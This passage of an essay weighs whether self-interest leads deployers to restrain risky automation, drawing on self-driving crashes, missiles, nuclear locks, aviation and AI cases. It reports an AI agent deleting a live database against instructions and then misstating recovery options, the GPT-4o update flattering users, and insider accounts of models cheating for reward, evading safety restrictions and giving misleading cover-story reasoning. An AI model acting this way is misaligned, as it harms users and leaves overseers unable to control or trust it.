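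The timing suggests that the engineers wanted a smoother ride, but they cited safety in their email, arguing that sudden manoeuvres could endanger other drivers. The accident record partly supports them. Before Tempe, Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another driver hit the Uber from behind. The software often detected obstacles that weren't there, so letting it brake hard carried a real risk.

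The engineers' decision was defensible if an alert operator was watching the road, and removing the second operator was easier to defend if the car could brake for itself. One engineer told Business Insider that teams often did not know what features other teams had disabled, and the NTSB found that the unit had no safety division or formal safety plan. Uber accepted each risk more or less knowingly, but apparently nobody was responsible for assessing their combined effect.

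Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash, a week before Arizona's governor suspended its permission. When it resumed nine months later, its cars drove at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with two operators and a camera that raised an alarm if the driver looked away. Uber also changed the frequency of its own radars to solve the interference problem, so it could keep Volvo's braking switched on. Uber's response is good evidence for the weak version of the self-interest argument. The radar change also suggests that Uber could have kept Volvo's braking on before the crash if it had thought the work worth doing.

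Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, which was about 80% owned by General Motors, ran driverless taxis. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi and fled. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then drove forward about 20 feet with her underneath, seriously injuring her.

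Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after a minor collision so that they would not block traffic. According to Cruise, which hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the cause, the taxi tracked the pedestrian correctly before the crash but misclassified the impact as a side collision, so it pulled over when it should have stayed where it was. An error in its map contributed, because the taxi was already in the outermost lane. Dan Luu, a software engineer who published detailed notes on the company's inquiry, records that the taxi could have gone up to 100 feet. It stopped early because one wheel was spinning against the pedestrian's leg, and the computer classified the difference in wheel speeds as a broken sensor.

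A manoeuvre meant to make the car safe caused much of the harm, as one would expect from Perrow's theory. The sequence of events was also unusual, and Cruise might reasonably have failed to foresee it. Cruise's conduct over the next three weeks is more revealing.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The lawyers found that more than 100 employees, including senior leaders, knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. Staff planned to play the full video in each meeting and let officials ask questions. In three meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing all of it, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The leaders were preoccupied with news reports that wrongly blamed their car for the first collision.

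That same day, safety and engineering staff asked whether to take the fleet off the road. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer said the data did not justify it. The taxis kept running, with the fault uncorrected, until California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash. Cruise then withdrew its cars nationwide and recalled 950 of them to change the software.

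Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM and that it reported nothing about GM's internal discussions. Luu thought the conduct the lawyers condemned was normal for a technology company and probably more open than most.

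In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving federal investigators a false record with intent to impede or influence their inquiry. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, Cruise left the dragging out of its written report and did not correct the omission in a second report ten days after the crash. However, Cruise had sent the agency the full video the day after the crash.

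Cruise had been under growing commercial pressure. Mathews (2024) interviewed 11 former employees and contractors for the Fortune article *In a single night*. One said that Cruise had an internal target of $150 million in annual revenue by the end of 2023. Some thought the cars were not ready. Another said that Cruise tested them thoroughly before the 2022 launch and at first reduced or stopped the fleet over even small problems. If these accounts are right, Cruise was more willing to stop its cars when it had few of them and little revenue to lose.

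Cruise paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million. It also agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine and proposed paying a state regulator $112,500. These payments were small compared with the loss of the permit, because GM had invested more than $10 billion in Cruise.

### Driver attention in Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla relies on its customers to supervise its system, as Uber relied on its operator. The Autopilot software steers the car and keeps its distance from traffic, while the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla therefore has much less control over its drivers than Uber had over its operator, and after a crash it can argue that the driver was at fault.

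The NTSB named drivers' inattention and overreliance on Autopilot among the causes of a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016 and another crash in California in 2018. After the Florida crash, it asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to find better ways to sense whether drivers were paying attention. At the time, Tesla mainly checked for slight pressure on the steering wheel.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) finished an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024. It reviewed 956 crashes and found 211 in which a Tesla hit something ahead that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. The agency concluded that Tesla's checks on driver attention were too weak for a system that let drivers do so little. These figures do not show that Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving,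 because they do not include the miles people drove safely with it.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add more warnings through a software update, though it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. The agency soon opened a second inquiry into whether the update worked, because crashes had continued and owners could reverse part of the change. Tesla made the correction more than six years after the NTSB's request and under pressure from a regulator, so it is poor evidence that the company would have acted voluntarily.

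In August 2025, a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over a fatal Autopilot crash in 2019. That October, NHTSA began investigating Full Self-Driving, a newer and more capable system that drivers must also supervise, after reports of cars running red lights. In February 2026, California dropped a threat to suspend Tesla's sales licence after the company stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its marketing there.

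### Whether the safer companies won

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor use Waymo, Cruise, Uber and Tesla to argue that the market rewards safety. They describe Waymo as cautious and open, Cruise as more aggressive, and Uber's self-driving unit as notoriously lax. When they wrote, Waymo was ahead, Cruise was about to close and Uber had sold its unit. They think safety helped cause these results, and they leave Tesla's case open.

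Cruise is Narayanan and Kapoor's best example. It lost its permit because of the crash and its dealings with regulators, and it never caught up with Waymo again. But when GM stopped funding the taxis in December 2024, it cited the time and money needed to expand the business, as well as growing competition (GM, 2024). The crash probably made all of these problems worse, so GM's explanation does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's, but it does make safety one cause among several.

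They also describe regulation as having played a "small but helpful role", which seems too modest in Cruise's case. The Department of Motor Vehicles stopped the taxis after Cruise's leaders had declined to, and customers had kept using them in the three weeks after the crash.

Uber sold its unit to another self-driving company, Aurora, in December 2020, nearly three years after the crash and during a pandemic that had badly hurt its ride business. The unit had been costing at least $600 million a year and was far behind its rivals. Good engineering may account for much of the pattern, since a company whose cars rarely need help will tend to have fewer accidents and a better product. Waymo had also been working on the problem since 2009, with Alphabet's money behind it. A company in such a strong position can be patient, which may explain some of Waymo's caution.

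Three companies are too few to separate these explanations. If safety had nothing to do with success, they would still finish in the predicted order one time in six. The ranking is also not fully independent of the outcome, because investigators examined Uber's and Cruise's files only after the accidents, and nobody has published a comparable inquiry into Waymo's internal decisions. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen funded, further complicates the comparison because it closed in 2022 without any accident like those in Tempe or San Francisco.

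Tesla is the hardest case for the claim, because aggressive deployment has not so far driven it out of the market. Despite the recall and the lawsuits, it was the world's most valuable carmaker at the end of 2025, and it had started its own taxi service in Texas that June. Investors may have valued it for its batteries, factories or promises, and later accidents could still hurt its business.

In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica, California. The student reported minor injuries, and the NTSB and NHTSA both opened investigations. One minor injury is little evidence of a company's overall safety, especially when its fleet is large.

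The four companies' histories show that a careless deployer can lose its business after an accident, at least where a regulator can revoke its permit. This supports the weak version of the self-interest argument, in the form Narayanan and Kapoor prefer. It gives little support to the strong version, because Uber and Cruise had strong reasons to fear such an accident and put their cars on the road anyway.

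### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

A chatbot failure is harder to define than a car crash, because a general-purpose chatbot holds millions of conversations on every subject. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. The company explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

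OpenAI acknowledged that, besides giving excessive praise, the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It traced this partly to a change in training. OpenAI trains its models by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to produce more of what scores well. For this update, it added a score based on whether users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI thought the new score had weakened the influence of the main one, which had been limiting flattery. Several changes that each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem.

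The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial that compared the reactions of a small number of users who received it with those of other users. Some expert testers, however, had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery before, but its release process had no test for it. Its managers released the update despite the testers' concerns because users seemed to like it. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call".

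The user trial could not have shown whether the testers' unease was justified, because it measured user approval, and much the same thing had caused the fault. A model that flatters people may well get better ratings from them, at least for a while. The testers' unease was the only evidence that did not depend on pleasing users, and OpenAI gave it less weight than the trial.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the metrics looked good.

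The withdrawal is some of the clearest evidence for the weak version. No regulator ordered it, and OpenAI completed it in about four days, while Boeing's aircraft kept flying for more than four months after the first crash. But OpenAI's decision was unusually easy, because it could easily restore the old version and users were posting absurd examples of the flattery online. A fault that users enjoyed and did not notice might have lasted much longer.

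Customers did not consistently object to the behaviour either. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, many users complained that they missed its warmth, and the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. This was not the version OpenAI had withdrawn in April, but the reaction shows that a company risks losing customers if it makes a chatbot less agreeable.

### AI agents with access to live systems

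An AI agent is a model that can answer questions and also act on a computer, for example by running commands or changing files. Its mistakes can therefore do damage before anyone reads its output.

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no further changes. It then produced a message wrongly stating that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. He announced that Replit would separate customers' development databases from their live ones.

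That separation was a standard precaution long before AI agents existed. Lemkin's instruction worked only if the model obeyed it, whereas the new arrangement limited what the agent could do if it disobeyed. Replit corrected the problem quickly, but it had sold the product without a protection that experienced programmers would have expected.

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, an AI coding agent that Amazon makes and uses, had caused a 13-hour interruption at the company's cloud-computing business the previous December. According to the newspaper's sources, engineers had let the agent make changes by itself, and it chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on.

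Amazon disputed this publicly, saying that the cause was human error because an engineer's access settings were broader than intended, and that the same thing could have happened with any programming tool. It added that the interruption affected a single service, used for examining cloud costs, in one region. Amazon had an interest in defending a product it sells, and the newspaper relied on unnamed employees, so outsiders can't easily settle how much the agent's own choice mattered.

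The two accounts are compatible, because the settings limited what the agent could delete and the agent's output determined what it deleted within those limits. Even by Amazon's account, the company had given an automated system more power than it intended. Amazon afterwards required a second person to review access to live systems, similar to the check that would have caught Knight Capital's missing code.

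## Cases of restraint: systems withheld, limited or withdrawn

Uber and Tesla both relied on a person behind the wheel to catch the software's mistakes. Google had tried the same arrangement with its own employees several years earlier and gave it up before anyone got hurt. Accident files leave out decisions like that, and the cases of restraint that outsiders know about are also a biased sample, because organizations tend to publicize decisions that reflect well on them.

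### Google's highway system

In autumn 2012, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, lent cars to employees from other parts of the company for their commutes. The volunteers drove to the highway, settled into a lane and switched on the software. They had signed a promise to watch the road the whole time and knew a camera in the car was recording them.

People using Google's automated driving system loved it and soon stopped watching the road. Google later described a man who turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop, because he wanted to charge his phone. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2017 that videos also showed people napping and putting on make-up. He said the company decided, within days of seeing someone asleep, to work only on cars that needed no help from a driver.

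Scharre explains that a steering wheel would not have made these volunteer commuters safe, because letting an inattentive person grab the wheel at highway speed in dense traffic is "merely the illusion of control". Better software would not have solved the problem either, at least until it hardly needed a driver, because the commuters paid less attention as they came to trust it more.

Google gave up a product that it might have sold long before Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015. No regulator had told it to stop and nobody had crashed, so this is close to the evidence required to support the strong version of the self-interest argument. But waiting cost Google less than it would have cost a carmaker. Its advertising business could pay for many more years of research, and a car that needed no driver promised a much larger market. The story also comes from Google itself, which told it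 while competing with Tesla's approach. And Google kept testing on public roads with trained drivers at the wheel, so it had lost faith only in supervision by customers.

### The anti-ship Tomahawk

The US Navy's Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, in service from 1982 to 1994, could search for a target by itself. Its range of about 250 nautical miles was much longer than that of the launching ship's sensors, so a helicopter, patrol aircraft or other distant sensor had to find the enemy first. By the time the missile arrived, the enemy had moved.

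The missile flew at about three quarters of the speed of sound, so it took roughly half an hour to travel 250 nautical miles. A ship steaming at 30 knots could travel 15 miles in that time. If the sighting was already an hour old at launch, the ship could be anywhere within 45 miles of where it was seen, an area nine times as large as if the sighting were fresh. The missile therefore flew a search pattern, and the wider it searched, the more likely it was to come across somebody else's ship.

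*Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre's book on autonomous weapons, reports that the US Navy's Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile could not reliably tell a warship from a merchant vessel. Bryan McGrath, a retired officer who had trained on it in the 1980s, told Scharre it was "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". Commanders might have accepted the danger to merchant ships in an all-out war with the Soviet Navy, but they were unlikely to get permission to fire in anything short of that.

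In 1981, before the decision to produce the Navy's antiship cruise missile, GAO's *Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs* reported that the fleet's ability to find and classify ships beyond the horizon was seriously limited, with identification "especially weak". This was the Navy's own judgement of its tests and exercises in 1978. Nobody had officially approved the need for the missile, but the Navy put it on ships in 1982.

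The Navy also worked on the problem by combining reports from satellites, patrol aircraft and radio direction-finders. This usually got the information to the firing ship in less than an hour, down from several. Even so, Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2* describes a 1980s simulation in which only 17 of 139 missiles, or 12%, hit the intended ship, against the Navy's goal of 90%. Another 53 hit other enemy ships and eight hit neutral ones, so about one in ten of the missiles that hit anything hit a neutral ship.

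Besides the fear of hitting the wrong ship, the risk of wasting the missile was a reason to get rid of it. GAO put its cost at about $4.4 million, five times that of the shorter-range Harpoon. The missile was also scarce and would not come back, so a captain who did not know where the enemy was had little reason to launch it. McGrath did not want to waste one on an empty patch of sea when he might "have to fight tomorrow". In a talk about his book, Scharre gave more weight to this objection than to the danger to merchant ships.

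The end of the Cold War also removed the Soviet fleet that the missile was meant to sink. The Navy converted its missiles to attack targets on land, and presidents wanted more missiles for that purpose. The U.S. Naval Institute attributes the anti-ship missile's short life to the targeting problem, but that problem was at least as bad in 1982, when the Navy accepted it. The main change by 1994 was that the anti-ship version had become less valuable.

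The Navy evidently made this choice out of self-interest, since no law or regulator required it. But self-interest led to restraint indirectly. The Navy fielded a weapon it could not control well, its officers avoided using it, and the Navy retired it once it had little to lose by doing so. The restraint was not permanent either. By 2024, the Navy was developing a seeker that would let Tomahawks attack ships again, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office. McGrath, who told Scharre "You've got to talk to the missile," most wanted a way to redirect it in flight, and Tomahawks now have a satellite link that lets a person do so.

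The missile's history fits Horowitz's prediction that militaries will avoid autonomous munitions that are no better than the alternatives. But militaries also reject machines for reasons unrelated to control. Scharre's *Army of None* describes how the US Air Force abandoned an experimental combat drone in 2006, when its budget was growing rapidly. The Navy later scaled back its own drone plans and ended up with a refueling tanker, even though Chinese missiles could outrange the jets on its carriers. Scharre attributed this largely to a culture that reserved combat for pilots. He also expected drones to weaken the objection that a munition is wasted if it finds no target, because a drone can fly home.

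### Locks on nuclear weapons

The dispute over whether to lock American nuclear bombs was also about giving up control for speed, although the bombs did not choose their own targets. By 1960, the United States had placed nuclear weapons with its NATO allies in Europe. A congressional inspection team found an allied aircraft waiting on a runway with armed nuclear weapons aboard and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When asked, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to take off without permission, and Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

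Agnew and others proposed a coded switch inside each weapon, so that someone who had a bomb could not set it off without the code. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines all opposed it. A weapon has to work whenever the president orders it and never otherwise. The services feared that a lock would keep it from working in a war. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that one device could not make the weapons both safer and quicker to use, and they thought readiness mattered more.

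President Kennedy overruled them in June 1962, in The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had told him what the locks might accomplish, in increasing order of difficulty:

- stop a single deranged person from using a weapon
- meet the legal and political requirements for American control
- prevent American or allied troops from using weapons without permission in a crisis or a battle
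- make a stolen weapon useless

Wiesner thought the available equipment would protect against a deranged individual and deter unauthorized use by troops, but a thief might still bypass it. He answered the services' main objection by arguing that, in an emergency, headquarters could give the code to the American custodian beside the weapon, making it as ready as it had been before the lock was fitted. The cheapest plan would have locked only the most urgent weapons, for $2.9 million. Kennedy chose the broadest plan, which covered American as well as allied forces and cost about $23 million.

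Congress and the White House acted after an inspection, without waiting for an unauthorized explosion. In that respect, the locks support the self-interest argument better than most military cases do. The United States had an overwhelming interest in controlling these weapons, but the services that operated them saw their own interest differently, because a commander would be held responsible for a bomb that failed to go off in wartime. The locks were installed only because civilians could give the services orders.

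Progress was slow even then. During the Cuban missile crisis that October, the Jupiter missiles in Turkey still had no locks, and the Joint Chiefs, on Kennedy's orders, told the American commander there to destroy them rather than let anyone launch them without the president's permission. The National Security Council's memorandum *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (March 1963) put the lock programme in the top priority category. Wiesner had expected the work in Europe to finish in August 1964. Yet in 1974, when two NATO members quarrelled, the secretary of defense learned that many of the smaller weapons had no locks, and it took another two years to fit them all. The services came to accept the locks partly because they could then spread weapons across more sites in a crisis without losing control of them.

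The government took longer to decide about missiles on American soil. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) deferred the decision until a feasibility report was ready. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, later said that until 1977 crews had to set their unlocking panel to eight zeros, a code they all knew. If so, the lock did not restrain them. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports the military's flat denial to Congress, and Blair (2015) repeated his claim in reply. Blair had worked with the equipment, while the Air Force had better access to the records and more reason to be embarrassed.

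### Commercial aviation

Airlines have automated more and more of flying since the 1960s, and flying has become much safer. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated that one passenger died for every 350,000 who boarded a flight worldwide between 1968 and 1977. Between 2018 and 2022, one died for every 13.7 million, even though those years include both 737 MAX crashes. The risk fell by a factor of 39, halving about every nine years. But in 2025, a collision over Washington and the crash of an Air India flight in Ahmedabad together killed more than 300 people.

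Aviation has a longer record than any other industry of adding automation while reducing deaths. Some of the improvement clearly comes from the automation, such as the equipment airliners have carried since the 1970s to warn pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. In Airbus's accident statistics, each new generation of aircraft has a lower rate of fatal accidents. However, Airbus sells the newest generation, and newer aircraft have better engines and structures as well as better computers.

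Automation has caused accidents too. Scharre's 2016 report describes the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 into the Atlantic. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The aircraft was flying normally when the pilots took over, but they misunderstood what it was doing and stalled it. All 228 people aboard died. Scharre blames the crash partly on automation that was hard for the pilots to follow.

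Aircraft manufacturers have not always corrected known faults voluntarily, even though they and the airlines have about as much reason to avoid accidents as any business could. Crashes are public, they kill customers and crew, and investigators can usually find the cause. In June 1972, a cargo door blew off a McDonnell Douglas DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario, and the pilots barely landed the plane. The head of the FAA agreed informally with the manufacturer that it would repair the doors without a compulsory order. In March 1974, the same kind of door blew off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, killing all 346 people on board. Records listed that door as modified, but the manufacturer had not finished the work.

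Airlines also learned less from one another than they might have. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a hill, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. In 1976, the government set up a confidential reporting system through which airlines could learn from one another's near misses. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, ran the system, and the FAA promised to waive many penalties for people who reported their mistakes.

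Outside pressure has also made airlines adopt automation sooner. Congress required collision-warning equipment on airliners in 1987, after a collision between an airliner and a small plane over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people. In other cases, regulators have held it back. Airbus and some airlines wanted to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rested, which would have allowed smaller crews on long flights. In 2025, a study for the European regulator found that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls, and the regulator shelved the idea.

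Nobody can say exactly how much of the 39-fold improvement is due to regulation, because machines, training, investigation and reporting all improved over the same decades. Comparing countries gives a rough indication. Barnett found that flying was still many times more dangerous in one group of mostly poorer countries, although airlines everywhere buy most of their jets from the same two manufacturers. Older aircraft and worse airports may explain part of the gap, but it suggests that modern equipment improves safety much less without strong institutions. Even some of the strongest institutions, however, allowed MCAS into service.

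Aviation therefore supports the self-interest argument mainly for a regulated industry. Airlines wanted to be safe, so they were willing to report mistakes and pay for equipment. They still needed someone with the authority to ground aircraft, and a way to learn from competitors' accidents.

### AI models withheld from release

AI developers have held models back several times. In February 2019, OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but withheld the full version. It feared that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam; its concern was not whether it could control the model. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

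Anthropic gave up more by voluntarily withholding its chatbot Claude. It trained the first version in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly to avoid speeding up competition. But it held back only until a rival had gone ahead. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and attracted an enormous number of users. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

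In November 2026, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), based on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. The article reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models, which had been hard and perhaps impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

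The sources described two causes. Developers train models by rewarding success on tests, and more capable models get better at cheating for the reward, sometimes by evading safety restrictions. Developers have also relied on reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, but the most advanced internal models sometimes left out their reasoning or gave a misleading "cover story". The companies were losing some of their ability to see what the models were doing, as well as to predict it. One researcher expected models smarter than people to "be able to trick us successfully".

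OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and pointed out that the company had delayed the first stage of training a recent model to improve its security. But some employees told Axios they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety.

This may be self-interest working as LeCun said it would. The companies have products that customers would pay for but doubt they can control them, and have not put them on sale. A harmful release could bring lawsuits, regulation and a loss of customers, so withholding them may be the profitable choice as well as the responsible one.

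The other reading is that the companies have already deployed these models internally. Mills reports that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. Unreleased models also caused some of the industry's most alarming safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The hack shows that an unreleased model can harm people outside the company that built it. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

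The second reading fits the facts better, because both companies are using these models for valuable work. Keeping the models off the market does reduce the danger, because fewer people can misuse them and the developer can still shut them down. But it does little about what employees feared most, a model that its own developer cannot contain. A company would give better evidence of restraint if it sharply limited its own use of a model or stopped training one. The delay Anthropic mentioned is a small example. The reports of these fears come from unnamed sources, some outside the two companies. But the reports are hard to dismiss, because there are more than two dozen sources and neither company denied the problem in its reply.

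### Why these deployers held back

In most of these cases, someone looked for the failure before it hurt anyone. Google filmed its commuters, the Navy simulated missile attacks, and Congress sent people to look at the runways. Boeing and Knight had the means to do something similar but did not. Where nobody looked in time, restraint came later and usually required outside pressure, as when the Air Force restricted Patriot after three deaths, or when GM closed Cruise after Cruise lost its permit because of a crash.

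It is less clear that organizations show restraint only when they would suffer from a failure themselves. A commuter asleep at the wheel could have ruined Google's project, and a crash can ruin an airline. But the owners of a neutral ship would have suffered most from a stray Tomahawk, although McGrath also worried about wasting an expensive missile, which was much closer to the Navy's own interest. A mistake with nuclear weapons would have harmed the whole country, which may be why its elected leaders wanted locks on them more than its commanders did.

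Nearly all the deployers that held back voluntarily had little to lose. Google could wait without losing much, and the Navy's most likely target had disappeared. Anthropic in 2022 is the main exception, and it stopped holding back within a year. AI developers now have much more to lose, since a company that stopped using its best model would give up that model's help with research while its rivals kept theirs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. In the race model, a company that would not hold back alone might well want limits that also bind its rivals.

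A developer that withholds a model from the public but uses it internally gives up much less than one that abandons the model entirely. It loses sales, but it can still use the model for research and denies competitors that use. A developer could therefore choose this arrangement out of caution, for commercial advantage or for both, and outsiders could not tell which from the arrangement alone.

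## Experiments: human supervision and lessons from near misses

Deployers often say that they control a machine because a person can override it. Google stopped believing this after watching videos of employees who commuted in its self-driving cars, but the Army, Uber and Tesla relied on someone to notice an error and step in. Experimenters can measure how well people usually do this by staging the same fault many times, with and without the machine's help, and counting how often people catch it.

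### Bainbridge's argument

Much of this research follows from *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper about factories and power plants by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. Bainbridge pointed out that an engineer who distrusts human operators will automate everything possible and leave them the tasks the engineer does not know how to automate. The operators then have to notice that the machine has gone wrong, work out why, and take over. These tasks are harder than the routine work the machine now does, which used to keep the operators in practice.

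An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting smoothly, with few adjustments, but operators who are out of practice tend to overshoot, and then cannot easily tell whether the swings come from a fault in the process or from their own corrections. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. In plants run by hand, some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but a person taking over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

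Watching for faults is also hard. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. If the computer does the job because it is faster and takes more factors into account than a person can, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them, and the operator can judge only whether they look acceptable.

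Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control on each shift, or practice in a simulator. She also wanted machines to fail obviously, because automatic controls can compensate for a growing fault until it is too large to correct. For failures that unfold within seconds, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary, and that without one "the process should not be built if the costs of failure are unacceptable." Bainbridge meant this as advice to engineers, whereas LeCun predicts that they will behave this way.

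Her last irony is that the better an automated system works, the less often operators intervene, and so the more training they need. But to a deployer trying to save money, training people for a system that seldom needs help looks like an unnecessary expense.

Thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that depend on technology and found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) have since provided some direct evidence that skills fade. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they later did without it. The researchers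 did not assign doctors or patients at random, so something else may have changed too, but Bainbridge would have expected such a drop.

### Noticing when the machine is wrong

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for engine malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed at either 87.5% or about 56% for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

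In the first of two experiments, participants caught about a third of the malfunctions that the automated routine missed when the routine stayed constant, compared with 82% when it kept changing. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. People who had nothing to do except watch the gauges caught nearly all the failures, so the others missed them because they had turned their attention to other work, not because the failures were hard to see.

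The psychologist Neville Moray later objected to calling this complacency. He argued that someone with three tasks should look less often at the one that seldom needs attention, and will sometimes miss a failure even when dividing attention as well as possible. That is a fair defence of the people who missed one malfunction in eight. It is weaker for those who missed almost half, because they did not do significantly better on their other tasks. Either way, a deployer that gives its supervisor other duties should expect the supervisor to miss some failures.

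In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick looked for automation bias by testing whether people with an automated aid would miss things they would have noticed without it. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a point on a map. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

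| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary events handled correctly, out of 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed when the aid failed to announce them, out of 6 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | No instructions |
| Correct overall, out of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen.

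But the students with the aid did better overall, so a deployer that compared total scores would keep it. The aid prevented about 11 mistakes on ordinary events and added about six on the events where it was wrong. That is a net benefit if all mistakes are equally harmful, but not if a mistake made when the machine is wrong does more than about 1.8 times the harm of an ordinary one. In air defence it could do far more, and average performance would not reveal the problem.

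Organizations often respond to such errors by adding a second person, as Uber did after its safety driver in Tempe failed to look up in time. In another experiment, with 144 students, Skitka compared people working alone with pairs who shared responsibility for watching. The students missed an average of 31% of the unannounced events, and pairs did no better than individuals. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss only about 10% of events. The second student in each pair also had to solve multiplication problems, to simulate a co-pilot's other duties, so a partner with nothing else to do might have helped more.

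Professional pilots made similar errors. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline pilots in a simulator where a cockpit message falsely reported an engine fire and no other instrument showed one. Every pilot who responded to the message shut down the engine, and about two thirds later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there. Their accounts would therefore have made the mistake seem more justified than it was, and accident investigators often have to rely on such accounts.

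### Experiments with Patriot crews

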